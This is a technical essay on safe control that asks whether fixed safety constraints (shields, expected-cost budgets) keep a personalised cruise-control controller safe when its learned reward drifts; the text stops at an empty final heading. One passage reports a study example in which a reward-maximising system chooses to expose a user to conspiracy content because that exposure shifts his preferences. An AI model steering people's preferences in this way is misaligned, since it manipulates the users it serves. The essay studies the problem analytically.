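# Does a fixed safety distance keep a controller safe when its learned reward drifts?

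## A car-following controller with a learned reward and a fixed minimum gap

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it when the vehicle ahead is too close. Manufacturers typically tune it for an average driver, although people differ widely in how they follow other vehicles. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested 63 people in a driving simulator and found that differences between drivers accounted for 52 to 77% of the variance in the study's main outcomes (*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, 2026). To account for these differences, researchers have built personalised versions, which infer a person's preferred gap from how they drive and try to match it.

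Such a system's inferences can be wrong or become outdated. Some designers therefore add a fixed constraint, a safety rule they write themselves that learning does not change, such as a minimum gap to the car ahead. Does the rule still protect people when the learned part goes wrong, given that the car has incomplete information about the road? What happens when the rule itself fails?

*A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that is a simple case of this problem. It combines a preference learned from real drivers, a planner that accounts for a variable it cannot observe, and a fixed minimum gap of 2 m.

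### From recorded driving to a command every second

The learned part is a reward, a number that measures how good a situation is. The controller chooses the actions that it predicts will give the highest total reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning looks at what a person did and searches for a reward under which those choices would have been the best available.

Sheng and colleagues took their driving data from a project in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that recorded everyday trips in 98 sedans. They kept stretches in which a car followed another for at least 30 seconds, at a gap under 120 m and a speed between 18 and 43 m/s (roughly 65 to 155 km/h), and studied the 49 drivers with more than ten such stretches. They divided the speed range and the gap range into five equal intervals each. The learned reward consists of one weight for each of the 25 combinations of speed and gap. For driver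 10575, the largest weight was on speeds of 28 to 33 m/s with gaps of 24 to 48 m.

Each gap interval in the grid is 24 m wide, so at any given speed the learned reward is the same at 1 m from the car ahead as at 23 m. For a driver who prefers the nearest interval, only the fixed rule penalises getting within a few metres of the car ahead.

To handle drivers with little data, Sheng and colleagues next grouped 42 of the drivers into four styles by the similarity of their weights. One group preferred high speeds and short gaps. Two groups preferred 28 to 33 m/s, one with a longer gap than the other, and the last group drove slowly with short gaps. The researchers tested the method on the remaining seven drivers, who each had more than 60 recorded stretches. They used at most ten stretches from each driver, found the group whose driving data most resembled the driver's, and assigned the driver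 that group's average reward.

The planner that uses the reward is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the controller must infer at least part of the state of the world from observations. Here the state consists of the speeds and positions of the two cars and the "intention" of the driver in front, which is hidden and can be hesitating, normal or aggressive. The controller can choose an acceleration of −0.6, 0 or 0.6 m/s².

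The controller cannot observe the intention, so it uses a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. The table gives the behaviour that Sheng and colleagues assumed for each intention. As an example, the last column shows the probability of each intention after the controller observes the car ahead brake once, calculated with Bayes' rule from a starting belief that the three intentions are equally likely.

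| Lead driver's intention | Brakes | Holds speed | Accelerates | Belief after one braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitating | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Normal | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Aggressive | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

One braking event raises the probability of "aggressive" in the controller's belief. But the belief support, meaning the set of states the controller has not ruled out, will always contain all three intentions, because any action is possible under each of them. Some safety methods use the probabilities in the belief, and others use only the support.

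Once a second the planner draws possible states from the belief, simulates what might follow from each action, and issues one acceleration command.

### Two ways to impose a minimum gap

Sheng and colleagues impose the 2 m rule as a limit on expected cost. Each step with a gap under 2 m incurs a cost of 10. The planner looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗR], among those whose expected total cost, E[Σ γᵗC], does not exceed a threshold *c*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) calls this threshold the cost budget, and *C-MCTS* (2023) defines it as the average cost allowed per episode. Because the limit applies to the average, a controller with a budget of 1 could spend one step under 2 m in every ten trips and still satisfy the constraint,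 ignoring discounting. The solver, CC-POMCP, enforces the limit by adjusting the weight it gives to cost as it searches.

The alternative is to block or change actions using a component outside the learned policy. A shield removes actions it judges unsafe, while a safety filter changes a continuous command, such as an acceleration, as little as safety requires. The test applies at every step, with no budget to use up. Researchers have proved theorems about shields under stated assumptions, but a working version may have no acceptable action available. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car that learns how a passenger weighs speed, smoothness and motion sickness, with a separate safety supervisor whose rules do not change. The supervisor projects the planned path 1.5 seconds ahead. If the path would leave the road or enter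 a zone around another vehicle, it substitutes the acceptable command that least changes the car's speed and heading. On 34 learning steps and 15 evaluation steps, none of its candidate commands was acceptable (a stuck state), so it used the one that delayed the predicted violation longest.

### What the thirty runs tested

Sheng and colleagues generated 30 simulated trips on a straight road. Each trip stayed mostly in states with fairly high reward. The average of the 30 trips kept a speed between 28 and 33 m/s and a gap between 24 and 48 m, the combination with the highest reward.

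That is good evidence that the planner follows its reward, but little evidence about the 2 m rule, because a controller without the rule would have had the same reason to stay 24 m back. Sheng and colleagues do not report the value of *c* or the number of steps with a gap under 2 m, and they did not run the controller with an altered reward. They do report that cumulative cost tended to fall as the planner ran more simulations per command. The cost must therefore have been above zero with few simulations, which means the car came within 2 m at least sometimes, either on the simulated road or in the planner's forecasts.

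The simulated traffic also braked gently. The car in front never braked harder than 0.5 m/s², and the following car could always match it because it could brake at 0.6 m/s². In the recorded driving, braking was classed as hard from 1.46 m/s². The 2 m minimum gap is also very small at these speeds, since a car travelling at 30 m/s covers it in about 0.07 seconds.

A constraint is *active* when it changes the action the controller would otherwise take. It *fails* when the true gap falls below the minimum even though the constraint is in place. An active constraint is compatible with perfect safety and may be the reason for it. Mo and colleagues' supervisor overrode the planner on 0.625% of steps for one simulated passenger and on 4.271% for another, who cared only about speed. The rules were the same for both passengers but the learned weights differed, so the supervisor intervened almost seven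 times as often for the second. Neither passenger's car had a collision. A constraint can also fail without being active, which is worse. If a sensor reports 10 m when the true gap is 1.5 m, the constraint has already failed and the controller does not react.

The average of the 30 trips suggests that the rule was rarely or never active, so the trips don't show how it would perform if the learned reward favored a gap smaller than the minimum.

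### How a learned reward drifts

Reward drift here means any change or error that makes the learned reward differ from what the person wants or from what the designers tested. It can happen in several ways, and some are harder for a fixed rule to handle than others.

The learned reward may be wrong from the start. Sheng and colleagues' headline result is that they matched drivers to the right group with 85.7% accuracy. They tested seven drivers, so six were matched correctly and one received another group's reward. This was their best result, obtained with 6, 8 or 9 recorded stretches per driver. With fewer than six stretches, accuracy was under 60%, which means at least three of the seven drivers were mismatched. They counted a match as correct if the group was the one nearest to the reward that the same method learned from the driver's other trips, and they did not check the matches with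 the drivers.

The method could also learn the wrong preferences. Sheng and colleagues note that people usually drive slowly and follow closely in heavy traffic, so their fourth style may partly reflect the roads those people used rather than their preferences. They also assumed that each car had one driver, so in a shared car the method would learn a blend of two people's driving.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observations of one agent's policy cannot fully identify its reward, even with perfect data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates that, for fixed dynamics (how actions lead to new situations), two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a "shaping" term. This term is Φ(s) minus the discounted average of Φ over the situations that may come next, where Φ can assign any number to each situation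 s. The ambiguity is harmless while the dynamics stay the same. But the average depends on the dynamics, so two rewards that explain the recorded driving equally well can recommend different driving once the dynamics change. Sheng and colleagues learned their rewards from real traffic but used them in a planner with three accelerations and an invented model of the driver ahead. Their rewards depend only on speed and gap, which narrows the ambiguity and may remove it, depending on the dynamics.

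A reward can be accurate when it is learned and wrong a month later because the person it describes has changed. People also ordinarily vary from one repetition to the next. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) analyses car-following data in which 24.7% of the residual variance lies within drivers. The automation itself might also change what people do, which would be a more awkward problem.

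Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, tested this in a driving simulator and analysed data from 28 drivers. They measured time headway, the number of seconds between the lead car passing a point and the following car passing it. Drivers averaged 3.78 seconds before automated following and 2.7 seconds afterwards. The manual baseline always came first, so some of the drop may come from familiarity with the simulator. The comparison between two automated settings is firmer, because the researchers balanced their order. Drivers cut their own headway by 1.25 seconds after automation that followed at 0.5 seconds, and by 0.9 seconds after automation that followed at 1.5 seconds. Most had judged the shorter setting unsafe, and 92% denied keeping the same distance afterwards.

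A controller that changes a person's preferences could serve either the earlier preferences or the ones it helped to produce. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem by letting actions alter the person's reward function as well as the world. In one example, a system can show conspiracy content to a user named Bob. Bob initially scores the first exposure at −100, but it changes his preferences, and he then scores later exposures at +100. A system that adds up the scores as Bob gives them will always choose to expose him if it looks more than two steps ahead. A system that uses only the initial reward, however, keeps serving preferences that the person may have outgrown. Sheng and colleagues' controller uses only the initial reward, and Mo and colleagues state that they assume preferences don't change during each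 learning experiment.

After delivery, some systems keep learning from data that their own driving produces. *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes one that stores a preferred gap for every speed. When the driver presses a pedal to close or widen the gap, the system adjusts the stored values, and after the trip it retrains the reward on those takeovers. In simulator experiments, this cut driver interventions by up to 62.8%.

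The controller's choices determine the data it can learn from. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the general theory of models that change the data on which they are later retrained. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of that field, separates loops in which a decision changes the person from loops in which earlier predictions determine the training data. Personalised cruise control can have both. A driver corrects a gap only after the controller has chosen it, and a record of takeovers does not include gaps that the driver merely tolerates. A decline in interventions does not show whether the stored gaps have moved towards the driver's preference or the driver has grown used to them, as Louw and colleagues' results would lead one to expect.

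The choice of which records to keep can also bias the result. Louw and colleagues measured people's driving directly, whereas Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, trained a personalised system on one driver's manual overtaking and on the occasions when the driver pressed the accelerator to override the cruise control. They left out overtakes in which the driver let the automation carry on, reasoning that only active intervention reveals what the driver wants. This is a reasonable way to isolate a signal, but a driver can use the accelerator only to request more acceleration. A filter like this could therefore push the learned behaviour in one direction over many rounds of retraining.

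Zhao and colleagues foresaw that emergencies or driver errors might push the stored gaps into an unreasonable range, so they clamped them between a fixed minimum and maximum time gap. This limits the gap the controller aims for, but the actual gap can still fall below the minimum, for instance when the car ahead brakes hard.

Multiplying every value of a reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares this to a change of units. Behaviour alone therefore cannot reveal the reward's scale, and a retrained reward may be larger or smaller than before.

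Whether this matters depends on whether the safety rule is part of the reward. Suppose the learned reward runs from −1 to 1 per step, the range to which Sheng and colleagues normalised their weights for grouping, and a designer subtracts a penalty of 10 for each step under 2 m. The penalty is then five times the difference in learned reward between the best and worst situations. If retraining multiplies the learned part by ten, the penalty is only half that difference, and the controller may earn more reward by driving too close. *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues, 2022) puts a collision penalty inside the reward in this way. The robot learned from 24 people how to drive past them, at a preferred minimum distance that averaged 1.1 m. The collision penalty was −5, against +5 for reaching the goal in a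 demonstration. The reward was hand-written and fixed, and the preferences entered through the demonstrations, so its scale did not drift, but the penalty would be vulnerable if it did.

In theory, a separate cost with its own budget avoids the problem, because rescaling the reward doesn't change which behaviours are permitted or which of them is best. Mo and colleagues instead limit the problem by forcing the learned weights to sum to one and keeping the weight on collision risk fixed.

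### Whether the guarantee depends on the reward, and whether it holds on the road

The constraint in Sheng and colleagues' controller does not include the reward. Whether a way of driving keeps expected cost below *c* depends on how the cars move, what the controller observes and how cost is defined, so a badly learned reward would lead an exact planner to a different choice from the same permitted set. One can prove or disprove this property mathematically for a given method, but it does not prevent a new reward from making the driving more dangerous within the limit. The old reward kept the car 24 m back and probably kept expected cost far below *c*, while a reward for close following could favor driving that raises it to the limit. The constraint would hold in both cases, but the number of dangerous moments would differ. The property also assumes an exact planner, and a real planner with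 one second to compute is not exact.

Whether the constraint holds on an actual road has to be tested, since a proof about the reward can't establish it. The calculation assumes that the car ahead brakes gently and that its driver has one of three intentions. Sheng and colleagues don't describe any error in the measured gap. If the sensors or traffic differ from the designers' assumptions (a deployment shift), the true gap can drop below 2 m even while the planner satisfies its constraint in every calculation.

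Reward drift can cause this second kind of problem even if the sensors and traffic stay the same. A new reward changes the policy, which takes the car into different situations (a control-induced shift). If the car has always kept 30 m back, its designers have little evidence of how well its sensors and brakes work at 5 m.

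## Proofs about constraints that block unsafe actions

The strongest case for a fixed constraint comes from theorems about shields, which block unsafe actions. If a shield meets certain conditions, the controller behind it never enters a forbidden state, no matter what reward it has learned. The designers must model everything that can happen on the road, but the proofs don't depend on the controller's objective.

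### A shield for a controller that observes the full state

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct a shield from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification separates acceptable sequences of events from unacceptable ones. The abstraction is a simplified model that has to include everything the real environment can do, and may include more. Together they define a game. The controller picks an action, the environment picks any outcome that the abstraction allows, and the controller loses if it ever enters a forbidden state. The *winning region*, W, is the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. In simplified notation, the shield permits these actions in state s:

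permitted(s) = {a : every state that can follow s under a is in W}

The running example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. A rule based only on the current level would act too late, because the valve could add 6 litres before it can close. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

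Suppose the system starts in W. By the definition of W, at least one action from each state in W keeps the system there, so the shield always has an action to permit. Every permitted action leads to a state in W, and W contains no forbidden states, so the system never reaches one. This holds whether the controller chooses among the permitted actions with an accurate reward, with a badly drifted one or at random, because no step of the proof uses the reward.

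Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It removes an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation, whatever the controller did afterwards. This leaves the controller free to perform well, but it also allows a drifted reward to lead the controller anywhere in the winning region, including its edge.

### A winning region worked out by hand

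*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes how to compute the winning region by working backwards from the set of forbidden states. The method adds every state from which the environment can force a move into the set, whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until the set stops growing. The states outside the set are the winning region.

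In this invented example, the gap between two cars is measured in squares of 2 m, and a gap of less than one square breaks the 2 m rule. The closing speed is the number of squares by which the gap shrinks each second, from 0 to 3. Once a second the controller either brakes or coasts. Braking lowers the closing speed by one, or leaves it at 0. Coasting raises it by one, up to 3, if the car ahead slows down, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The gap then shrinks by the new closing speed. For simplicity, the gap never grows.

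At a gap of 1 and a closing speed of 2, even braking brings the gap to 0, so this state is dangerous although the car has not yet broken the rule. The same is true of gaps of 1 and 2 at a closing speed of 3. The next pass adds a gap of 3 at a closing speed of 3 to the dangerous set. From that state, coasting brings the gap to 0, and braking leads to a gap of 1 at a closing speed of 2, which is already in the set. A further pass adds no states. The table shows what the shield permits in each state.

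| Closing speed | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Gap 4 | Gap 5 | Gap 6 | Gap 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | brake | both | both | both | both | both | both |
| 1 | brake | brake | brake | both | both | both | both |
| 2 | dangerous | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake | both |
| 3 | dangerous | dangerous | dangerous | brake | brake | brake | both |

The table would be the same whether the driver likes a gap of seven squares or one, and whether the car ahead slows in half of all seconds or one in a million.

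If the reward drifts until the controller always prefers a smaller gap, the controller coasts wherever the table permits it and brakes elsewhere. If the car ahead slows from time to time, the follower ends up at a gap of 1 and a closing speed of 0, and it stays there while the shield blocks coasting every second. The controller never breaks the 2 m rule, but few passengers would consider the result safe.

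### Shields for a controller that has to infer the state

A real car does not observe everything that matters. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, extended winning regions to this setting, and Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined the resulting shields with learning agents. Their shields work on the belief support. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, write out the update. After action a and observation z, the support B becomes

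B′ = {s′ : P(s′|s,a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z|s′) > 0}

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, and O(z|s′) is the probability of observing z in state s′. The update depends only on whether each probability is above zero.

A belief is *winning* for an avoid-specification if some policy, starting from that belief, has zero probability of ever reaching a forbidden state. Junges and colleagues prove that two beliefs with the same support, meaning they give nonzero probability to the same states, are either both winning or both not winning. The sizes of those probabilities don't matter because a one-in-a-million chance of being in a doomed state rules out winning just as a one-in-two chance does.

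A *permissive policy* assigns a set of allowed actions to each belief support. It is an avoid-shield if every action it allows from a winning support leads to a winning support, whatever the controller observes next. Carr and colleagues' central theorem for avoid-shields is that every policy that takes only allowed actions is winning.

The reasoning follows the earlier proof. At the start, the support is winning and contains the true state. Each allowed action keeps the support winning, and each update keeps the true state inside it. A winning support contains no forbidden state, so the true state is never forbidden. This proof doesn't use the reward either, and Junges and colleagues point out that the winning region does not depend on rewards or on the sizes of the transition probabilities.

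The theorem covers every policy, including those that learning has not yet produced, so the proof still holds if the controller retrains its reward after each trip. It also holds if the reward is wrong from the start or if the automation itself has shifted it.

Suppose the car in the grid measures the gap exactly but cannot measure the closing speed. At a gap of 4, with no other information, the support contains all four closing speeds. Coasting is safe at closing speeds of 0 and 1 but not at 2 and 3, so the shield permits only braking. One second later the gap is 4, 3 or 2, which reveals the new closing speed. The car is no less safe for the missing information, but it has to brake even at closing speeds of 0 and 1, where it could have coasted. If the car starts at a gap of 3 instead, the support includes a doomed state, so no action is guaranteed to be safe, however unlikely that state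 is.

### What the model has to contain

The guarantee requires that the initial support contain the true state and be winning. If a driver switches the system on at a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 3, the shield has no action it can allow. Koenighofer and colleagues note that designers need to define a fallback, such as braking or the least dangerous action available, for states outside the winning region.

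The model must also contain every transition that the real world can make. If P is the real transition function and P′ the model's, Carr and colleagues' condition for an avoid-shield is

P(s′|s,a) > 0 ⇒ P′(s′|s,a) > 0

for all states and actions. Extra transitions in the model are harmless to safety, although they may make the shield stricter. (The sentence that introduces the theorem in their paper puts the condition the other way round, but the proof needs the direction in the formula.)

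So the model must include every possible transition, but it doesn't need their probabilities. Suppose that braking on ice sometimes fails to lower the closing speed, and the grid model omits this. The shield then lets the car reach a gap of 2 at a closing speed of 2, where one second of failed braking reduces the gap to 0. This happens less often if ice is rare, but the theorem no longer rules it out.

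Adding the transition for failed braking to the model restores the theorem but makes the shield too restrictive. If braking can fail any number of times in a row, every state with a closing speed above 0 is dangerous. The shield must then forbid coasting even at a closing speed of 0, because the closing speed might rise, and a car that can never coast is useless. Probabilistic shields avoid this by permitting actions whose estimated risk is below a threshold, but their guarantees depend on the probabilities being correct.

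Carr and colleagues also require the model to be correct about what the sensors can report, though its transition probabilities and rewards may differ from reality. In the car example, suppose the gap is 4 and the closing speed is 3, but the controller doesn't know the speed. The car brakes, and the gap and closing speed both fall to 2, but the sensor reads a gap of 4. If the model treats readings as exact, the update rules out the true state and leaves only a gap of 4 at a closing speed of 0, where the shield permits coasting. If the car coasts, the gap falls to 0 one second later.

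A model that allowed for errors of two squares would have kept the true state in the support and permitted only braking. The theorem therefore still applies when sensors make errors, provided the designers include those errors in the model. If an error occurs that they did not foresee, the theorem no longer guarantees safety, even if the reward has not changed and the controller detects nothing unusual.

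Sometimes the controller observes something that contradicts the abstraction, its model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts this as a win for the controller, since the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. From then on, the shield permits every action. This convention is reasonable for a proof, but it would leave a car without the shield's protection, so a designer would want a separate monitor that brings the car to a safe condition after such an observation.

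### When the shield leaves no action or no way forward

A shield that blocks every action satisfies the definition of an avoid-shield, because no allowed action leads anywhere bad. Carr and colleagues warn that avoid-shields can create deadlocks in this way. A shield that permits every action staying within the full winning region avoids deadlocks, since each support in the region has at least one such action. But algorithms often find only part of the region. Junges and colleagues therefore require that part to be *deadlock-free*, meaning that every support in it has an action whose possible successors all stay in that part.

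Checking only a short way ahead can also lead to a stuck state. In the grid, a shield that looked one second ahead would allow coasting at a gap of 6 and a closing speed of 3, because the gap would still be at least 3 squares. From there, braking leads to a gap of 1 at a closing speed of 2, and then every action breaks the rule. The short horizon of Mo and colleagues' supervisor may explain some of its stuck states, although it could also have had too few candidate commands.

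A controller can stay safe without ever reaching its target. To prevent this, Carr and colleagues use *reach-avoid* shields, which block actions that could lead to a dead end or a forbidden state. The goal is to avoid forbidden states with certainty and reach the target with probability one. This requires a model that contains exactly the transitions possible in reality, because a transition that exists only in the model might be the only route to the target.

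The shield still cannot make the controller go to the target. The theorem for reach-avoid shields assumes that the policy is *fair*, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. Junges and colleagues observe that most reinforcement-learning policies are fair because they choose at random among all actions. A planner that always issues the command with the highest estimated value may not be fair, and a drifted reward could keep it in the same few states forever. The learned part therefore affects whether the controller reaches the target, but not whether it stays out of forbidden states. Even with a fair policy, there is no upper bound on the number of steps needed to reach the target.

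### What a computer can decide

An algorithm can always decide whether a finite POMDP has a policy that avoids the forbidden states with probability one. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) traces this result to earlier work on games with partial observation. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

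The difficulty comes from the number of belief supports. The grid above has 28 states. If the car measured the gap but not the closing speed, each of the seven gaps would have 15 possible supports, for a total of 105. If it measured neither, there would be 2²⁸ − 1, or about 268 million. Junges and colleagues avoid listing all the supports. They use a solver for logical constraints to search for simple winning policies and build up a region from them. Their method handles models with billions of supports but may miss part of the winning region, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but still safe. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu split the model into smaller pieces with a shield for each, which let them handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than other methods could.

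The problem becomes harder if a designer asks for slightly less than certainty, such as a policy that avoids the forbidden states with a probability above 0.999. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) recall in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether such a policy exists. Chatterjee and colleagues add that even approximating the best achievable probability is undecidable. Whether a policy meets a threshold depends on the exact probabilities in the beliefs, and a finite POMDP can have infinitely many beliefs, though it has only finitely many supports.

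An algorithm can decide the threshold problem for a fixed number of steps, and can check a given controller with finite memory in polynomial time. Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that observes the colour of its cell but not its position. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A controller that moves right three times reaches a place where it can stay safe forever with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so it passes a threshold of 0.7. They also prove that if any policy exceeds the threshold, some controller with finite memory does too. A search can therefore eventually find such a controller if one exists, but may run forever if none does.

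Chakraborty and colleagues' method certifies one controller, so someone has to run the check again if a retrained reward produces another. An avoid-shield that meets its conditions covers both controllers, which is important when a controller keeps learning.

### Drift changes how often the shield has to act

The reward matters again when a shield occasionally fails, because it affects how often the controller tests the shield. A perfect shield works equally well whether it is tested once a year or every second. Engineers who design safety systems for industrial plants call each occasion when the system has to act a *demand*. For a shield, a demand is a step on which the constraint is active, or would be if the shield were working. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, note that a failed safety system is not hazardous until a demand occurs.

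Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, express the relationship as

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

One example is a system that releases gas from a drum when the pressure gets too high. To stay within the same hazard rate limit, the system can fail on at most 0.5% of demands if there are 2 demands a year, but on at most 0.05% if there are 20.

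Suppose that each demand on a car's shield has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing it to fail, and that the controller takes 3,600 steps an hour. This failure probability is invented, as are the demand rates in the table's first and last rows. The demand rates in the middle rows are the shares of steps on which Mo and colleagues' supervisor intervened for two simulated passengers.

| Steps with a demand | Demands per hour | Failures per hour | Average time between failures |
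|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.00036 | 2,778 hours |
| 0.625% | 22.5 | 0.0225 | 44 hours |
| 4.271% | 154 | 0.154 | 6.5 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 360 | 0.36 | 2.8 hours |

The shield is identical in every row. If a driver's learned reward drifts so that demands rise from 1 step in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the shield fails a thousand times as often. Not every failure would cause a collision. A designer who tested the shield only with the original reward might never have seen it fail. Approving an imperfect shield therefore means approving it for some range of demand rates, and the learned reward can take the car outside that range.

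The independence assumption matters a great deal. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, considers a safety system that breaks once in 25 years on average and stays broken until a yearly test finds the fault. With one demand every ten years, the formula gives a hazard rate of 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years. With 100 demands a year it gives two hazardous events a year, which is impossible, because the system itself breaks only 0.04 times a year. The formula that King uses for a single-channel system levels off:

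H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))

H is the hazard rate, λ is the rate at which the system breaks, D is the demand rate and T is the time between tests. Once demands are frequent, H is close to λ, and further demands barely increase H.

A shield's failures can be lasting or brief. If its distance sensor freezes until a mechanic replaces it, King's formula fits better, and drift matters less once demands are already common. If the shield fails because of a brief misreading or an unmodelled patch of ice, more demands give it more chances to fail. Those chances may come in clusters, since a car that follows closely for ten seconds can make ten demands under the same sensor error. Counting them as ten independent trials would overstate the number of separate incidents.

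The probability of failure per demand can also change with the reward, because a reward that favors shorter gaps puts the car in less-tested situations. If the model omits something that happens only at short range, such as how some drivers react to a car close behind them, the failure probability measured at long range is too low for short range. The thousandfold increase in the table would then be an underestimate.

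## Constraints on expected cost, and how their solvers perform

An avoid-shield permits only actions that carry no risk under its model, and on an icy road there may be no such actions. A limit on expected cost permits some risk but requires the average cost to stay below a budget. The 2 m rule in Sheng and colleagues' car-following controller takes this form. The learned reward affects how much of the budget the controller uses, and it can also affect whether the planning software stays within it.

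### A budget for the average

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) defines a CMDP by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward and a cost for each move, and an initial state. As in the car-following controller, the task is to maximize expected total reward while keeping expected total cost within the budget, *c*. In the partially observable form, the belief takes the place of the state. The cost of action a in belief b is Σ b(s)C(s,a), the average of its cost over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. A 1-in-10 chance of a step that costs 10 therefore counts as a cost of 1. Unlike a shield built on the belief support, this calculation depends on the probabilities, so a belief that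 understates the chance of a short gap tenfold also understates the cost tenfold.

An invented example shows why reward drift matters. Each step spent closer than 2 m has a cost of 10, the budget for expected cost is 1, and there is no discounting. Plan A never breaks the 2 m rule. Plan B breaks it for one step with probability 0.3, so its expected cost is 3.

While the learned reward favors A, the controller always follows A and the risk of a violation is 0. Suppose the reward then drifts until it favors B. Following B every time would exceed the budget, but the controller may choose between the plans at random. The best permitted policy follows B one time in three, which uses the whole budget and raises the risk to 0.1. The constraint caps the risk at 0.1 however strongly the reward favors B, but it does not keep the risk at 0, where it was when the designers tested the car.

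Random choice is normal in these problems. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) developed CC-POMCP, the solver that Sheng and colleagues used, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*. In one of their test problems, a policy must choose randomly to be optimal. A passenger would find that the same car in the same situation sometimes follows closely and sometimes does not.

### A price on cost

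Most solvers turn the budget into a price. They introduce a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which measures how much reward the controller must gain to justify one unit of cost. The constrained problem then becomes

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of V_R − λ(V_C − c)

where V_R and V_C are a policy's expected total reward and cost. For any fixed λ, this is an ordinary planning problem with the reward R − λC. If V_λ is the best total achievable with that combined reward, the solver needs the λ that minimises V_λ + λc.

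In the example, let plan A earn 0 and plan B earn 2. V_λ is then the larger of 0 and 2 − 3λ. The quantity to minimise is 2 − 2λ when λ is below 2/3 and λ when it is above, so the minimum is at λ = 2/3. At this value of λ the two plans tie, so the controller can mix them in whatever proportion meets the budget. The minimum value is also 2/3, which equals the reward from following B one time in three.

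Lee and colleagues prove that the curve always has this shape, with straight segments and no false minimum. A solver can therefore find the right λ by raising it when the current policy is over budget and lowering it when the policy is under budget.

A designer could skip the search and fix λ in advance, which means subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. The table compares a fixed λ of 1 with a budget of 1.

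| B's advantage in reward | Fixed penalty, λ = 1 | Budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | always A, risk 0 | always A, risk 0 |
| 2 | always A, risk 0 | B one time in three, risk 0.1 |
| 4 | always B, risk 0.3 | B one time in three, risk 0.1 |
| 20 | always B, risk 0.3 | B one time in three, risk 0.1 |

The last three rows could all describe the same driver, with the reward in different units. Under the budget, λ rises with the reward, so the behaviour stays the same. The fixed penalty is safer than the budget when B's advantage is 2, but only because of the reward's units.

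### How CC-POMCP chooses an action

CC-POMCP uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures by random simulation and stores the results in a tree of actions and observations. Lee and colleagues' version starts with a random λ and repeats the first four of these steps until it runs out of time.

1. It draws a possible state of the world from the belief.
2. It simulates a sequence of actions from that state. At each point in the tree it picks the action with the highest Q_R − λQ_C, plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Q_R and Q_C are the average total reward and cost in earlier simulations that took the same action there.
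3. It adds the new reward and cost to the averages along the path.
4. It takes the action that now looks best at the root of the tree, which represents the present moment, and changes λ by α(Q_C − c), where α is a step size that shrinks over time.
5. When the time is up, it issues the action with the highest Q_R − λQ_C. If several actions nearly tie, it chooses among them at random, with probabilities that bring the expected cost as close as possible to the budget.
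6. It subtracts the expected cost of that step from the budget, divides the remainder by the discount factor γ, and starts again from the new belief. If it chose at random, it also accounts for the cost of the actions it might have taken instead.

Lee and colleagues prove that λ approaches its optimal value as the number of simulations grows, under stated assumptions. The theorem does not cover a planner that must stop after one second, and in the car-following runs, enforcement of the 2 m rule depended partly on computing time.

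### How the reward's scale can still matter

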